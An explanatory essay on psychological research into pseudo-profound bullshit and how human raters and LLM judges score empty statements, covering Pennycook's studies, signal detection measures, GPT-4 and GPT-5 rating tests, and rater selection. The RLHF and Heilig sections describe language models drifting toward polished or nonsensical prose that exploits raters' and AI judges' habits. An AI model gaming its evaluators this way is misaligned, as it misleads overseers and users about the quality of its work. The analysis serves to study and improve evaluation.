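# Pseudo-Profound Bullshit and the Judging of AI: What the Psychology Shows About AI Judges and Their Human Overseers

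## What pseudo-profound bullshit is, and who judges AI output

Psychologists use the term "pseudo-profound bullshit" for grammatical sentences that string impressive words together without concern for meaning or truth, and that can seem deep at first reading. *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015), by Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, began experimental work on the subject. It gives the example "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." Nobody meant anything by this sentence, which was randomly assembled from familiar buzzwords, yet many people who read such sentences credit them with some depth.

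The finding bears on artificial intelligence because somebody has to judge what AI systems write. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from text to predict and generate language, now produce far more prose than anyone can check line by line. The judges are either people or AI judges, meaning LLMs that score, rank or review text, often another model's output. Are AI judges fooled, as people are, by statements that sound impressive but mean little? And could capable models exploit the same habits in their human overseers, the people whose ratings or approval are used to train, test or accept an AI system's work? Research on AI judges began using the psychologists' material when *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) tested GPT-4 and other LLMs on pseudo-profound statements.

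### What counts as bullshit

In *On bullshit*, an essay first published in 1986, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) argues that the essence of bullshit is "indifference to how things really are". Liars have to keep track of the truth because they mean to lead others away from it. Bullshitters choose their words for some other purpose, such as making a good impression, and they hide the fact that the truth played no part in the choice. Bullshit can therefore happen to be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy of the real thing but is still wrong because of how it was made.

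Bullshit also differs from error, because people who make a mistake, even a careless one, were trying to get something right. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a story about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who visited his friend Fania Pascal after her tonsil operation. She told him she felt like a dog that had been run over, and he answered in disgust that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Pascal was not lying, because she did feel awful. In Frankfurt's reading, Wittgenstein was offended because she had not tried to describe her feeling accurately.

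This definition depends on the speaker's state of mind, which a reader cannot inspect from the text alone. In *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defined bullshit by features of the text instead. He was concerned with academic prose that has "unclarifiable unclarity", meaning that the text is obscure and any clear version of it makes a different claim. An honest person can produce this kind of bullshit. Cohen quotes a sentence about dialectic by the French philosopher Étienne Balibar as a perfect specimen, and adds that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker.

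In a footnote, Cohen prints Michael Otsuka's explanation of how honest people come to write such things. Some academics aim to be profound. They can see when a clear sentence they have written is shallow, but when nobody can clarify a sentence, its shallowness is hidden and they can go on thinking it profound. So they keep the obscure sentences when they edit, without intending to deceive anyone.

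Cohen also proposes testing whether a statement is unclear by adding or removing "not" and seeing if the statement becomes any more or less plausible. "Hidden meaning does not transform unparalleled abstract beauty" sounds about as good as the original, so anyone who agreed with the original had understood nothing in it. Cohen says the test is sufficient but not necessary to show that a text is unclear, since it will miss some unclear texts. It can also wrongly flag meaningful sentences if the reader doesn't know the subject. Someone who knows no physics will react the same way to a meaningful sentence about quantum fields and to its negation.

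The same holds for hard but meaningful writing in general. Cohen's examples are Hegel and Heidegger, whom critics have often called bullshitters. He argues that their defenders have to show that the writing makes sense under a resourceful reading, and that showing the two philosophers cared about the truth would not help. A rater with many answers to get through may lack the time and knowledge to find such a reading.

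Poetry is a harder case, because a good poem may also be impossible to restate clearly. Cohen could have excused poems because poets offer them as poems, but that would have brought the author's intention back in. Instead, he adds the condition that bullshit of his kind must also lack suggestiveness, the power to stimulate thought and reward more than one interpretation. This is the weakest point in his account, because a willing reader can find something suggestive in almost any string of abstract nouns. Pennycook and colleagues cite the critic William Empson on a kind of ambiguity in which the passage conveys nothing and readers have to invent statements of their own. Someone who rates a random sentence as profound may be rating a statement they invented.

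Pennycook's team avoided part of the difficulty by taking statements from two websites that shuffle words into grammatical frames. One draws on the tweets of Deepak Chopra, the bestselling author of *Quantum Healing*, and the other on a list of profound-sounding words. Because a program picked the words at random, the statements have no intended meaning for a reader to miss. The team defines bullshit as something that "implies but does not contain adequate meaning or truth", and in these statements the implied meaning comes from the syntax. "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract" has the same six words as the opening example but is mere nonsense, because nobody would take it for an attempt to communicate.

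Definitions based on the text are easier to apply to AI output than Frankfurt's. A competent reader can tell whether a paragraph has any content without studying an LLM's inner workings to find out whether it can be indifferent to truth. Pennycook's team acknowledges, though, that random statements are an extreme case. An AI system's answer usually has some content and some padding, so *Machine Bullshit* (2025) looks for milder forms in LLM answers: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

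### How people and models judge AI output

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pays workers through outside platforms to do safety evaluation, adversarial testing, and what its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls "preference selection". In preference selection, a worker reads alternative answers to the same request and picks the better one. Members of the public do much the same on Arena, a website where users compare answers from anonymous models and their votes feed a public ranking.

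Developers use such choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people, or a reward model standing in for them, rate highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. First, the developer trains an LLM to follow instructions. Second, the developer collects people's choices between answers and uses them to train a reward model, which takes an answer and returns a single number predicting how much raters would like it. Third, the LLM writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the LLM to make high-scoring answers more likely.

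The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as they can. Nothing in the procedure asks why a rater preferred A. If raters lean towards polished prose whenever they cannot check the content, the score will rise with polish.

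*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its main title with Lambert's book, describes people's choices as noisy and partial observations of what they really value. Lambert calls the reward learned from these choices a proxy at best and warns of over-optimization, in which an LLM pushed hard enough towards high scores drifts to answers that score well without being better. Developers limit this by penalizing the LLM for moving too far from its starting point. An LLM can come to exploit its raters' habits this way without planning to, because training makes whatever scored well more frequent. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the LLM on the choices themselves without a separate reward model, so any habits behind those choices still influence the LLM.

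Raters have good reason to care about style. Lambert argues that tone and layout strongly affect how people learn from an answer, and he credits RLHF with much of what makes current models pleasant to use. A rater who prefers the better organized of two equally correct answers has chosen well. Raters go wrong when they let style decide between answers that differ in substance.

AI judges are used mainly because human ratings are slow and expensive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical prompts. In one, the judge rates a single answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, writing out its reasoning before the number. In another, it compares two answers on helpfulness, accuracy and "depth of explanation". A third format includes a reference answer, which is useful for factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. Prompts vary a good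 deal. To pick the best of several answers, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used a scale from 0 to 100 and told the judge to return only the number. A judge that has to assess depth without a reference answer can only go by the text in front of it, so a pseudo-profound passage could mislead it.

According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), paired comparison is the main format for collecting preference data, whereas single scores matter more for reward modeling, grading against a rubric and feedback on students' work. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used AI judges in place of human raters to train models on tasks whose answers no program can check. Training with a judge that compared pairs took about six times as long as training with one that scored single answers, because the number of comparisons grows with the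 square of the number of candidate answers. This is a strong practical reason to prefer single scores.

Training does not need such a judge when a program can verify the answer, as with many mathematics problems, because developers can reward correctness directly. Judges are useful for work that a program cannot verify, such as advice, explanations, reviews and long reports. They also help people decide whether to accept a model or a piece of its work. For example, Anthropic's system card draws on an automated audit of the new model's behavior and includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's alignment assessment, the part of the document that evaluates whether the model behaves as intended.

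*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) observes that developers often evaluate an AI judge by its correlation with human preference. That correlation is reassuring only to the extent that the people were right, and it cannot reveal a weakness that people and models share.

### Discrimination and response bias

A judge who calls most empty statements profound may be unable to tell them from meaningful ones, or may rate everything generously. Pennycook's team considered both explanations, which call for different remedies. Discrimination is how well a judge separates meaningful from empty items, regardless of how generous the judge is overall. Response bias is the tendency to rate everything high or low. Bullshit receptivity, the average profundity that a person or model assigns to pseudo-profound statements, depends on both.

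Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint stimuli, pulls them apart. Each statement gives the judge some impression of depth, which varies from item to item, and the judge says "profound" when the impression passes a threshold. Let H be the share of meaningful statements that the judge calls profound, and F the share of empty ones. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. The formulas, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give them, are

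d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures discrimination, the distance between the average meaningful statement and the average empty one as the judge perceives them. A d′ of zero means the judge cannot tell the two kinds of statement apart. The bias measure c is the threshold's position relative to the neutral point midway between the two averages. A negative c means the judge leans towards answering "profound".

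| | H (meaningful) | F (empty) | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Judge B | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 0.80 | −1.24 |

Judge B separates the two kinds of statement almost as well as A. B accepts four empty statements in five mainly because it is far more generous, and a stricter threshold would remove nearly all of the difference between the two judges. H − F nevertheless makes B look half as discerning as A because, as Stanislaw and Todorov warn, it confounds discrimination with bias. Pennycook's "bullshit sensitivity" score, the average rating of genuine motivational quotations minus the average rating of the bullshit, has a related limitation. It cancels generosity only if a generous judge adds the same amount to every rating, which the judge can't do when ratings are already near the top of a five-point scale.

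The judging format also matters, because a judge's generosity affects single scores but doesn't show up in paired comparisons. A judge who sees a meaningful statement beside an empty one and must pick the deeper doesn't use a threshold, so the theory predicts that A and B would both choose correctly in about 72% of pairs. Pairing doesn't help a judge who is poor at telling meaningful statements from empty ones.

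These measures assume that the judge's impressions follow a normal curve for both kinds of statement, with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as particularly doubtful. Testing it requires ratings rather than yes-or-no answers, because a five-point scale contains four possible thresholds and so yields four pairs of H and F to compare. Small sets of items cause a further problem. A judge who calls all ten meaningful statements profound has an H of 100%, for which z is infinite, and the common correction is to enter 95% instead. A study that shows its judges only empty statements yields F but not H, and d′ and c can't be calculated without both.

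## How people rate the depth of empty statements

To measure bullshit receptivity, Pennycook and colleagues showed people sentences that a program had randomly assembled, without telling them so, and asked how profound each one was. They told participants that they were interested in "how people experience the profound" and that the statements came from "relevant websites". They asked participants to think for a moment about what each statement might mean, then rate it as 1 ("not at all profound"), 2 ("somewhat profound"), 3 ("fairly profound"), 4 ("definitely profound") or 5 ("very profound").

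In the first study, 279 undergraduates at the University of Waterloo in Canada rated how profound they found ten statements such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat profound" (2) and "fairly profound" (3). Only 18% of the students gave an average rating below 2, and 27% gave one above 3.

The other three studies recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and added material for comparison. The second included ten real tweets by Deepak Chopra, which the researchers picked for their vagueness. The third added ten motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and ten mundane statements, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". The fourth used only random statements and motivational quotations.

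| Study | Participants | Pseudo-profound statements | Motivational quotations | Mundane statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 | 2.6 | – | – |
| 2 | 187 | 2.46 | – | – |
| 3 | 114 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 232 | 2.29 | 3.13 | – |

The figure for the third study includes the Chopra tweets. In the second study the tweets scored 2.77 on their own, a little above the random statements. Mundane statements had a low average, and four out of five of their ratings were a 1, which shows that most people weren't calling everything profound.

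Average ratings of empty statements are moderate, and all fall below the middle of the scale. The scale itself leans towards depth, because four of its five labels describe a statement as at least somewhat profound. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people naturally assume a statement in a psychology study is meant to convey something. A rater who reads an AI system's answer probably assumes the same.

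### Who gives the high ratings

Pennycook's team also tested how participants reason, how many words they know and what they believe. One of the tests, the Cognitive Reflection Test, consists of problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical problem, a patch of mold doubles in size every day and covers a loaf of bread in 40 days, and the test-taker has to work out when it covered half the loaf. Many people answer 20 days, but the correct answer is 39. The researchers report correlations as r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two measures have no linear relationship.

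Students who did better on this test gave the random statements lower ratings (r = −0.33), and so did students with larger vocabularies (−0.37). In the second study, people who believed more in the paranormal gave higher ratings (0.35), as did people who said they trust their intuition (0.30). People who said they enjoy hard thinking did not give reliably lower ratings (−0.13), so performance on reasoning problems predicted the ratings better than self-reported enjoyment of thinking did.

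Correlations of this size describe groups much better than individuals. If both measures follow a normal curve, an r of −0.33 means that, of two people, the one with the higher reflection score gives the lower profundity ratings about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Later studies have mostly found the same links. A meta-analysis by Geraldy Sepúlveda-Páez and colleagues in *Applied Cognitive Psychology* combined 46 experiments from 26 articles, with more than 13,600 participants. According to Dolan's *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* (2025), cognitive reflection had the strongest negative correlation with receptivity, and verbal and arithmetic skills had somewhat weaker ones. Most of the data came from Canada and the United States, and the experiments used slightly different versions of the scale. One of the most robust results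 was that people who are receptive to empty statements also find motivational quotations profound, which could mean that they judge generously rather than badly.

### Readiness to accept and failure to notice

Pennycook and colleagues propose two mechanisms, which correspond to response bias and poor discrimination. The first is a general readiness to accept statements. They base it on an argument by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, following Spinoza, that people must first believe a statement to understand it, and that rejecting it then takes additional effort. In a 1993 experiment by Gilbert and two colleagues, people with depleted mental resources came to believe information that the experimenters had tagged as false. Some readers may expect every statement to mean something and never get as far as rejecting it.

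The other mechanism is a failure to notice conflict. The words in "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity" don't fit together, but a reader who doesn't notice this has less reason to stop and ask what the sentence means, and may take its vagueness for depth. Pennycook's team quotes the anthropologist Dan Sperber, who wrote that readers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp".

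Generous readers would rate everything higher, whereas readers who fail to notice conflicts would overrate mainly the empty statements. The third study found signs of both. Twenty-two of its 114 participants rated even the mundane statements unusually high. They also rated the empty statements higher and did worse on a set of reasoning problems, so generosity explains part of the result. But across all participants, reasoning scores correlated at −0.33 with ratings of the empty statements and at only −0.12 with ratings of the quotations, so good reasoners were not just harsher about everything. The weaker correlation could be due to chance.

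Inattention could produce a similar pattern. People who click through a survey without reading will do badly on reasoning problems and give ratings scattered around the middle of the scale. This raises the average for statements that attentive people rate low, but hardly changes it for the quotations, whose average is already close to 3. Inattention would also explain why poor reasoners rated the mundane statements higher (r = −0.24), a link that largely disappeared when the researchers removed the 22 unusual raters. Pennycook's team excluded people who admitted to answering at random, and found that leaving out those who failed attention checks changed the results little. Inattention therefore probably doesn't explain everything, but this kind of survey can't establish that reflective thinking protects people, because education or motivation might affect both the test scores and the ratings.

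*Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes three experiments in which thinking critically about one's reasons and explaining them lowered receptivity to pseudo-profound statements, but not to scientific nonsense or fake news. Perhaps reflection helps more when readers can see from the words alone that a sentence is empty than when they need outside knowledge.

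### Why subtraction changes the result

Pennycook's subtracted score, the average rating for quotations minus the average for empty statements, can rank people differently from raw receptivity, which is the average for empty statements alone. A rater who averages 4 for the quotations and 3 for the empty statements has twice the receptivity of one who averages 2.5 and 1.5, but both have a subtracted score of 1. A third rater who averages 3 for both is as receptive as the first but has a subtracted score of 0.

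The subtracted score correlated with reasoning at 0.23 in the third study but at only 0.10 in the fourth, which could be chance. Simple arithmetic explains the drop. Let r(Q) and r(E) be the correlations of reasoning with ratings of the quotations and of the empty statements, and let s(Q) and s(E) be the standard deviations of those ratings. The correlation of reasoning with the difference is then

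[r(Q) × s(Q) − r(E) × s(E)] / s(D)

where s(D) is the standard deviation of the difference. For the third study this gives (−0.12 × 0.69 + 0.33 × 0.90) / 0.90, or about 0.24, which matches the reported value apart from rounding. For the fourth it gives (−0.14 × 0.67 + 0.21 × 0.82) / 0.81, or about 0.10. Reasoning had a weaker link with the empty statements this time, and good reasoners were also stricter about the quotations, which the subtraction cancels out. When the researchers left out everyone who knew of Chopra, whose distinctive style may have influenced the ratings, the correlation was 0.19.

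Raw and subtracted scores also relate differently to people's beliefs. In the fourth study, belief in conspiracy theories and belief in alternative medicine correlated with higher raw receptivity (r = 0.17 and 0.24) but not with lower subtracted scores, which suggests that these believers were more generous raters but about as discerning as other people. Paranormal belief correlated with both higher raw receptivity (0.30) and lower subtracted scores (−0.21).

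A subtracted score depends on the comparison statements, and researchers disagree about how to classify them. Pennycook's team treats "A wet person does not fear the rain" as conventionally profound. *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views of Cruz, Rubio, Trump and Conservatism* (Pfattheicher and Schindler, 2016) gives the same sentence as an example of a "simple mundane" statement. Participants in that study rated such statements 3.16 on average and the empty ones 2.66. The quotations also use plain words while the empty statements use abstract ones, so a rater who merely dislikes abstract language would get a good subtracted score without noticing that anything was empty. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of statements should correspond more closely.

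### Can a random sentence be profound?

Researchers who use these scores all assume that the random sentences deserve low ratings. Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, objects that they can't decide this in advance. Dalton read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for over a decade. The friend found it interesting and asked who had said it. In Buddhism, Dalton explains, "phenomena" are the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, so the sentence can mean that contemplating wholeness calms them.

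Dalton compares such sentences to Zen koans, like the question about the sound of one hand clapping, and to music that John Cage composed partly by chance. Dalton argues that researchers should ask what happens to readers who contemplate a sentence for minutes or even days. People who gave high ratings may have been more tolerant of paradox, a trait Dalton associates with Eastern cultures. Dalton doesn't defend every statement, though, and got nothing from one about "the quantum soup itself".

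A reader commenting on Language Log's *New frontiers in bullshitology* cites the philosopher J. L. Austin, who wrote that "Sentences are not as such either true or false". Someone who doesn't see what Austin meant would have to read further to find out whether the sentence is empty. This is a fair objection to judging Chopra's tweets out of context, but it doesn't apply to the random sentences, which have no surrounding work to read.

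Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) reply in *It's still bullshit* that a statement is bullshit because of how someone produced it, whatever meaning a reader finds in it. They had expected people to find meaning in the sentences and wanted to measure how readily people do so. They say Dalton's point would undermine the method only if random sentences were as likely as human ones to seem profound, but their participants rated the human quotations as more profound.

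They also tested whether high ratings might reflect insight. If so, good reasoners' tendency to give lower ratings should weaken or reverse for the sentences in which people most easily find meaning. The team went back to the second study and compared the five highest-rated random statements with the five lowest-rated. Good reasoners gave lower ratings to both sets, and the correlation was stronger for the higher-rated set (−0.36 against −0.23). The correlation with vocabulary was about the same for both sets (−0.26 against −0.25), which also counts against the insight explanation.

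The reply defends the findings well, but it makes it harder to call high ratings mistakes. In 2015 the team said that bullshit lacks adequate meaning, so anyone who found a statement profound was wrong about the text. If a statement counts as bullshit only because of how it was produced, a reader can find real depth in a random sentence and be wrong only about where it came from. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that reflective people may be able to find a meaning but realize that they supplied it themselves. A rater who doesn't realize this may credit an AI model with the rater's own thinking.

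### Scientific and corporate nonsense

A high rating is harder to defend as personal interpretation when the statement is worded as a fact about physics. In *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020) replaced the central words of physical laws with random entries from a physics glossary. One of the resulting statements includes the phrase "the total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". In three online studies, 1,948 Americans rated how truthful ten such statements were on a five-point scale. People who found them truthful also tended to find pseudo-profound statements profound (r = 0.60). The first two studies included real physical laws, which participants rated only slightly more truthful than the nonsense (3.01 against 2.75). Evans and colleagues concede that the real laws may have been too difficult for their participants.

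People with more faith in science rated both the nonsense (r = 0.12) and the real laws (r = 0.15) as more truthful. Their raw ratings of the nonsense alone would suggest gullibility, but their subtracted scores show that they separated the two very slightly better than other people did (r = 0.07). All three correlations are small.

Knowing some science did little to protect people from scientific nonsense. The third study tested the scientific literacy of its 1,040 participants with seven true-or-false questions, such as whether the center of the Earth is very hot. After the researchers accounted for receptivity to pseudo-profound statements, people with higher scores were not reliably less receptive to scientific nonsense. Literacy did slightly weaken the link between the two kinds of receptivity. In the regression, each standard deviation of pseudo-profound receptivity went with 0.66 standard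 deviations of receptivity to scientific nonsense among people with low literacy (one standard deviation below average), and 0.54 among people with high literacy (one above).

These results provide little evidence about experts, because the questions were elementary. The third study also left out the real physical laws, so it could not test whether literate people are better at telling laws from nonsense.

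Shane Littrell, a researcher at Cornell University, has built a similar scale for business language. Fortune (2026) quotes Littrell's definition of bullshit as "dubious information that is misleadingly impressive, important, informative, or otherwise engaging". This definition excludes the ordinary jargon people need at work. According to PsyPost's *New study finds link between receptivity to corporate bullshit and weaker leadership*, participants rated how much "business savvy" each statement expressed, from none at all to a great deal.

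Littrell's four studies had 1,018 participants in total. According to the abstract, reproduced in Stewart-Williams's *People Prone to Corporate Bullshit Tend to Make Worse Leaders*, receptivity to corporate bullshit is distinct from a general liking for corporate speech. More receptive people did worse on tests of analytic thinking and made worse decisions about work. Littrell measured those decisions with questions about hypothetical situations, so the results don't establish how receptive people perform in their jobs. Still, Littrell's scale is closer to many real rating tasks than the original scale is, since an AI-written strategy memo is more likely to sound like a company report than like one of Chopra's tweets.

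### Adding a famous name

Pennycook's participants saw the statements without an author, but outside the laboratory people usually know who is speaking. *Who said it?* (2020) presented empty statements and meaningful quotations on their own, under the name of a famous author, or inside a short story. Each participant rated statements in all three contexts in the first study and in only one context in the second. A famous name made the empty statements seem more profound but had an inconsistent effect on the meaningful ones. Where a name raises the ratings of only the empty statements, it narrows the gap between the two kinds.

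*Are we more receptive to bullshit when it comes from a source we trust?* (Brogden, 2020), a thesis that Pennycook supervised, found no boost from naming a trusted source. In its main experiment, 317 people rated real quotations from Chopra and the psychologist Jordan Peterson, with or without the names. Naming Chopra made no difference, and naming Peterson slightly lowered the ratings. This was a weak test because everyone had already answered questions about the two men, so people who weren't shown the names could guess the sources.

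Fans gave higher ratings whether or not they saw a name, but admiration may not fully explain this. In an earlier study for the same thesis, people who liked Peterson more also gave higher ratings to random sentences made from Chopra's vocabulary (r = 0.37), which suggests that some of them tended to rate statements generously.

*Bullshit is deemed more credible if attributed to a scientist* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022) describes a much larger study, in which 10,000 people in 24 countries found the same empty statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual guru. According to The Swaddle's *People find nonsense credible if they think a scientist said it*, 76% of participants gave the scientist a rating at or above the middle of the credibility scale, compared with 55% for the guru. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, by researchers from the study, adds that the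 difference was largest among atheists, whereas religious participants tended to see significance in both versions. The study doesn't show how either source would compare with an anonymous author.

Developers can prevent some of this influence by hiding which model wrote an answer, as Arena does, but the answer itself may still mention a famous scientist.

### Choosing human raters

Dolan (2025) reports in *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits* that the least capable detectors often believe they are better than others. A developer who recruits volunteers because they are confident that they can spot empty prose may therefore not get raters with good judgment. A reasoning test would be more objective, but Pennycook's results suggest that it wouldn't help much. The correlations between reasoning and the subtracted score were 0.10 to 0.23,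 which means the better reasoner of two people would also be the more discerning one only about 53% to 57% of the time.

It makes more sense to test directly whether candidates can tell meaningful passages from empty ones. The developer could take both kinds from the field in which the candidates will work, match them for vocabulary and length, and calculate how well each candidate's ratings separate them. Selecting by raw receptivity score would exclude generous raters who discriminate well and admit harsh ones who don't. If the raters will give single scores, the developer can also use the test to measure each rater's generosity and correct for it.

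A developer would still need to check such a test against the actual job, in which a rater may have to find one empty paragraph in a long, mostly sensible answer. Before using the test to select people, the developer could hide empty paragraphs in real answers and see whether the candidates with the best scores are better at finding them.

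## How language models rate empty statements and answer nonsense questions

Pennycook's rating task consists of written statements and a five-point scale, so researchers can give it to a language model almost unchanged. In 2023, Eugenio Herrera-Berg and four colleagues gave it to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and five smaller models. Their paper, *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, reports that GPT-4 gave the empty statements an average of 3.70, compared with 2.56 for people. Developers have long since replaced all six models, so these numbers don't describe current ones. The study still matters because GPT-4's high ratings look like gullibility but may mostly reflect generous scoring.

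### Six models on the profundity scale

The smaller models were Flan-T5 XL, Vicuna 13B, Tk-Instruct 11B and two versions of Meta's Llama-2 13B, one with RLHF and one without. Herrera-Berg's team used five sets of statements. Three had 30 empty statements each: those from Pennycook's second study, new ones built by the same procedure, and ones made by swapping words between the original sentences while keeping their grammar. The other two were Pennycook's ten mundane statements and ten motivational quotations.

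The new sentences helped check whether GPT-4's ratings depended on memory, because they could not have been in its training data. The published ones could have been, perhaps next to a remark that they were bullshit. Ratings didn't differ between the three sets of empty statements, so memory probably made little difference.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so the researchers repeated each test 20 times. They also tried ten prompts. One used the instructions that Pennycook's participants had read, two added worked examples, and seven asked the model to reason step by step.

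GPT-4 ranked the three kinds of statement in the same order as people did, with mundane statements lowest and quotations highest, but it rated them all higher. The researchers found no reliable sign that the size of this excess depended on the kind of statement (p = 0.40), which points to response bias. If GPT-4 rated every kind of statement 1.14 points higher than people did, its gap between quotations and empty statements was as wide as the human gap.

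This evidence for a pure response bias is not strong. With only ten quotations and ten mundane statements, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Averages alone also aren't enough to calculate d′, which depends on how much the ratings of meaningful and empty statements overlap.

Most of the smaller models had a clearer problem telling the empty statements from the others. Flan-T5 and Vicuna overrated only the empty statements, and both versions of Llama-2 overrated them more than the other statements. Tk-Instruct gave low ratings even to the motivational quotations, so its low ratings of the empty statements don't show that it noticed they were empty. Its developers had trained it on more than 1,600 tasks, some involving common sense, and Herrera-Berg's team suggests that this made it overcautious.

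The researchers also treat 3 as the line between profound and not profound. People's average rating for the empty statements was below 3 and GPT-4's was above it, so the paper concludes that people saw the statements as non-profound and GPT-4 did not. The scale's labels don't support that line, because even a 2 means "somewhat profound". People, who averaged 2.56, also saw some depth in the statements, though less than GPT-4 did, and more than a quarter of the students in Pennycook's first study averaged above 3.

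Some of the 30 statements may not have been empty, because the set seems to include ten of Chopra's real tweets. Using the averages from Pennycook's second study, twenty random statements and ten of the tweets would score 2.56, which is exactly the human figure in the comparison with GPT-4. It is harder to call a high rating a mistake when somebody meant the sentence.

A general tendency to rate statements highly doesn't seem to fully explain GPT-4's ratings of the empty statements. Two of the ten prompts included worked examples, one in the first and three in the second. These examples lowered GPT-4's ratings of the empty statements until they no longer differed reliably from people's, but didn't change its ratings of the mundane statements or the quotations. If the examples had only made GPT-4 stricter overall, those ratings should have fallen too, so the examples made its ratings better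 at separating empty statements from the rest. GPT-4 could apparently already tell the two kinds apart, but didn't mark statements down for being empty until the examples showed what the researchers wanted.

The examples may instead have taught GPT-4 to mark down the New Age style of the empty statements. Having it rate meaningful sentences in the same style would separate the two explanations, because a model that had learned only to mark down the style would give those sentences low ratings too.

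The seven step-by-step prompts had no reliable effect, but the models may have had no room to write out any reasoning before giving a rating. According to the paper, they returned their rating as a single token, the small unit of text that a language model produces at each step, and the same limit may have applied to these prompts. Newer models often reason at length before answering, so this result is a poor guide to them.

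Llama-2 with RLHF rated every kind of statement higher than the version without it did. Herrera-Berg's team takes this as a hint that human feedback makes models more credulous. One pair of models can't establish that, and since ratings rose for every kind of statement, the change again looks like more generous rating overall.

The models also agreed with people, to some extent, about which statements were deeper. After the researchers controlled for the kind of statement, each extra point in a model's rating went with an average human rating 0.15 points higher. Because many of the statements were random, this agreement could mean that the models and the people were responding to the same impressive words.

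### Literary nonsense and the GPT-5 models

Christoph Heilig instead asked OpenAI's later models how good a passage was as literature. He leads a research group on early Christian stories at Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) in Munich and, according to LMU's *The discourse around AI has quasi-religious overtones* (2025), studies how LLMs affect the interpretation of the New Testament.

Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked language models to rate each version out of 10. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a report from the news agency AFP, covers his tests of models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4. The models consistently gave nonsense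 higher ratings, even with reasoning switched on. One of the highly rated passages begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash".

Rewriting a single passage rules out generosity as the reason the nonsense scored higher, because a merely generous judge would score the plain version highly too. But the plain version is very flat, and few readers would rate its literary quality highly. A judge could reasonably prefer a baffling line with striking images to three bare sentences. A fairer test would compare the nonsense with vivid prose that makes sense.

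Henry Shevlin, who helps to direct an AI research center at Cambridge and took no part in the tests, told AFP that it is "just not clear to me that it's so very different for human beings". Pennycook's third study partly supports him, because its participants also rated impressive-sounding nonsense well above plain statements that made sense. However, they were rating profundity, and they rated meaningful quotations above both. AFP's article doesn't include the models' scores or any human ratings of the same passages, so it doesn't settle whether GPT models rate nonsense more highly than human readers do.

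Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and asked the models to evaluate them. The nonsense made some evaluations more favorable and others less so. Only the more favorable ones show that a model was fooled, because a judge has good reason to mark an argument down for containing gibberish. These cases are also more worrying than high scores for literary quality, because nobody could defend them as a matter of taste.

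Heilig conjectures that models develop this preference by training on AI judges' scores. A new model may learn to write whatever the judge scores highly, including prose that people can't make sense of. If that model later serves as a judge, it may pass the preference on. Heilig told AFP that he found such effects persisting through successive versions.

The conjecture predicts this persistence, but the persistence could have a simpler cause. Successive models from one company are trained on much of the same text and in similar ways, so they could share a taste without any judge passing it on. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one on scores from AI judges and the other on human ratings, then compare how the copies write and what they rate highly.

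The scoring rubric in *POLARIS* (2026), a method for guiding small models to write long stories, penalizes language that "sounds plausible but does not actually mean anything when examined". Stories that repeatedly sacrifice meaning for sound get the heaviest penalty. The rubric also penalizes long runs of similes, even if each one works by itself, but exempts ornate prose whose effects are justified. The rubric suggests that models produce such empty prose, which is one part of Heilig's conjecture, but it doesn't show that they learned it from AI judges.

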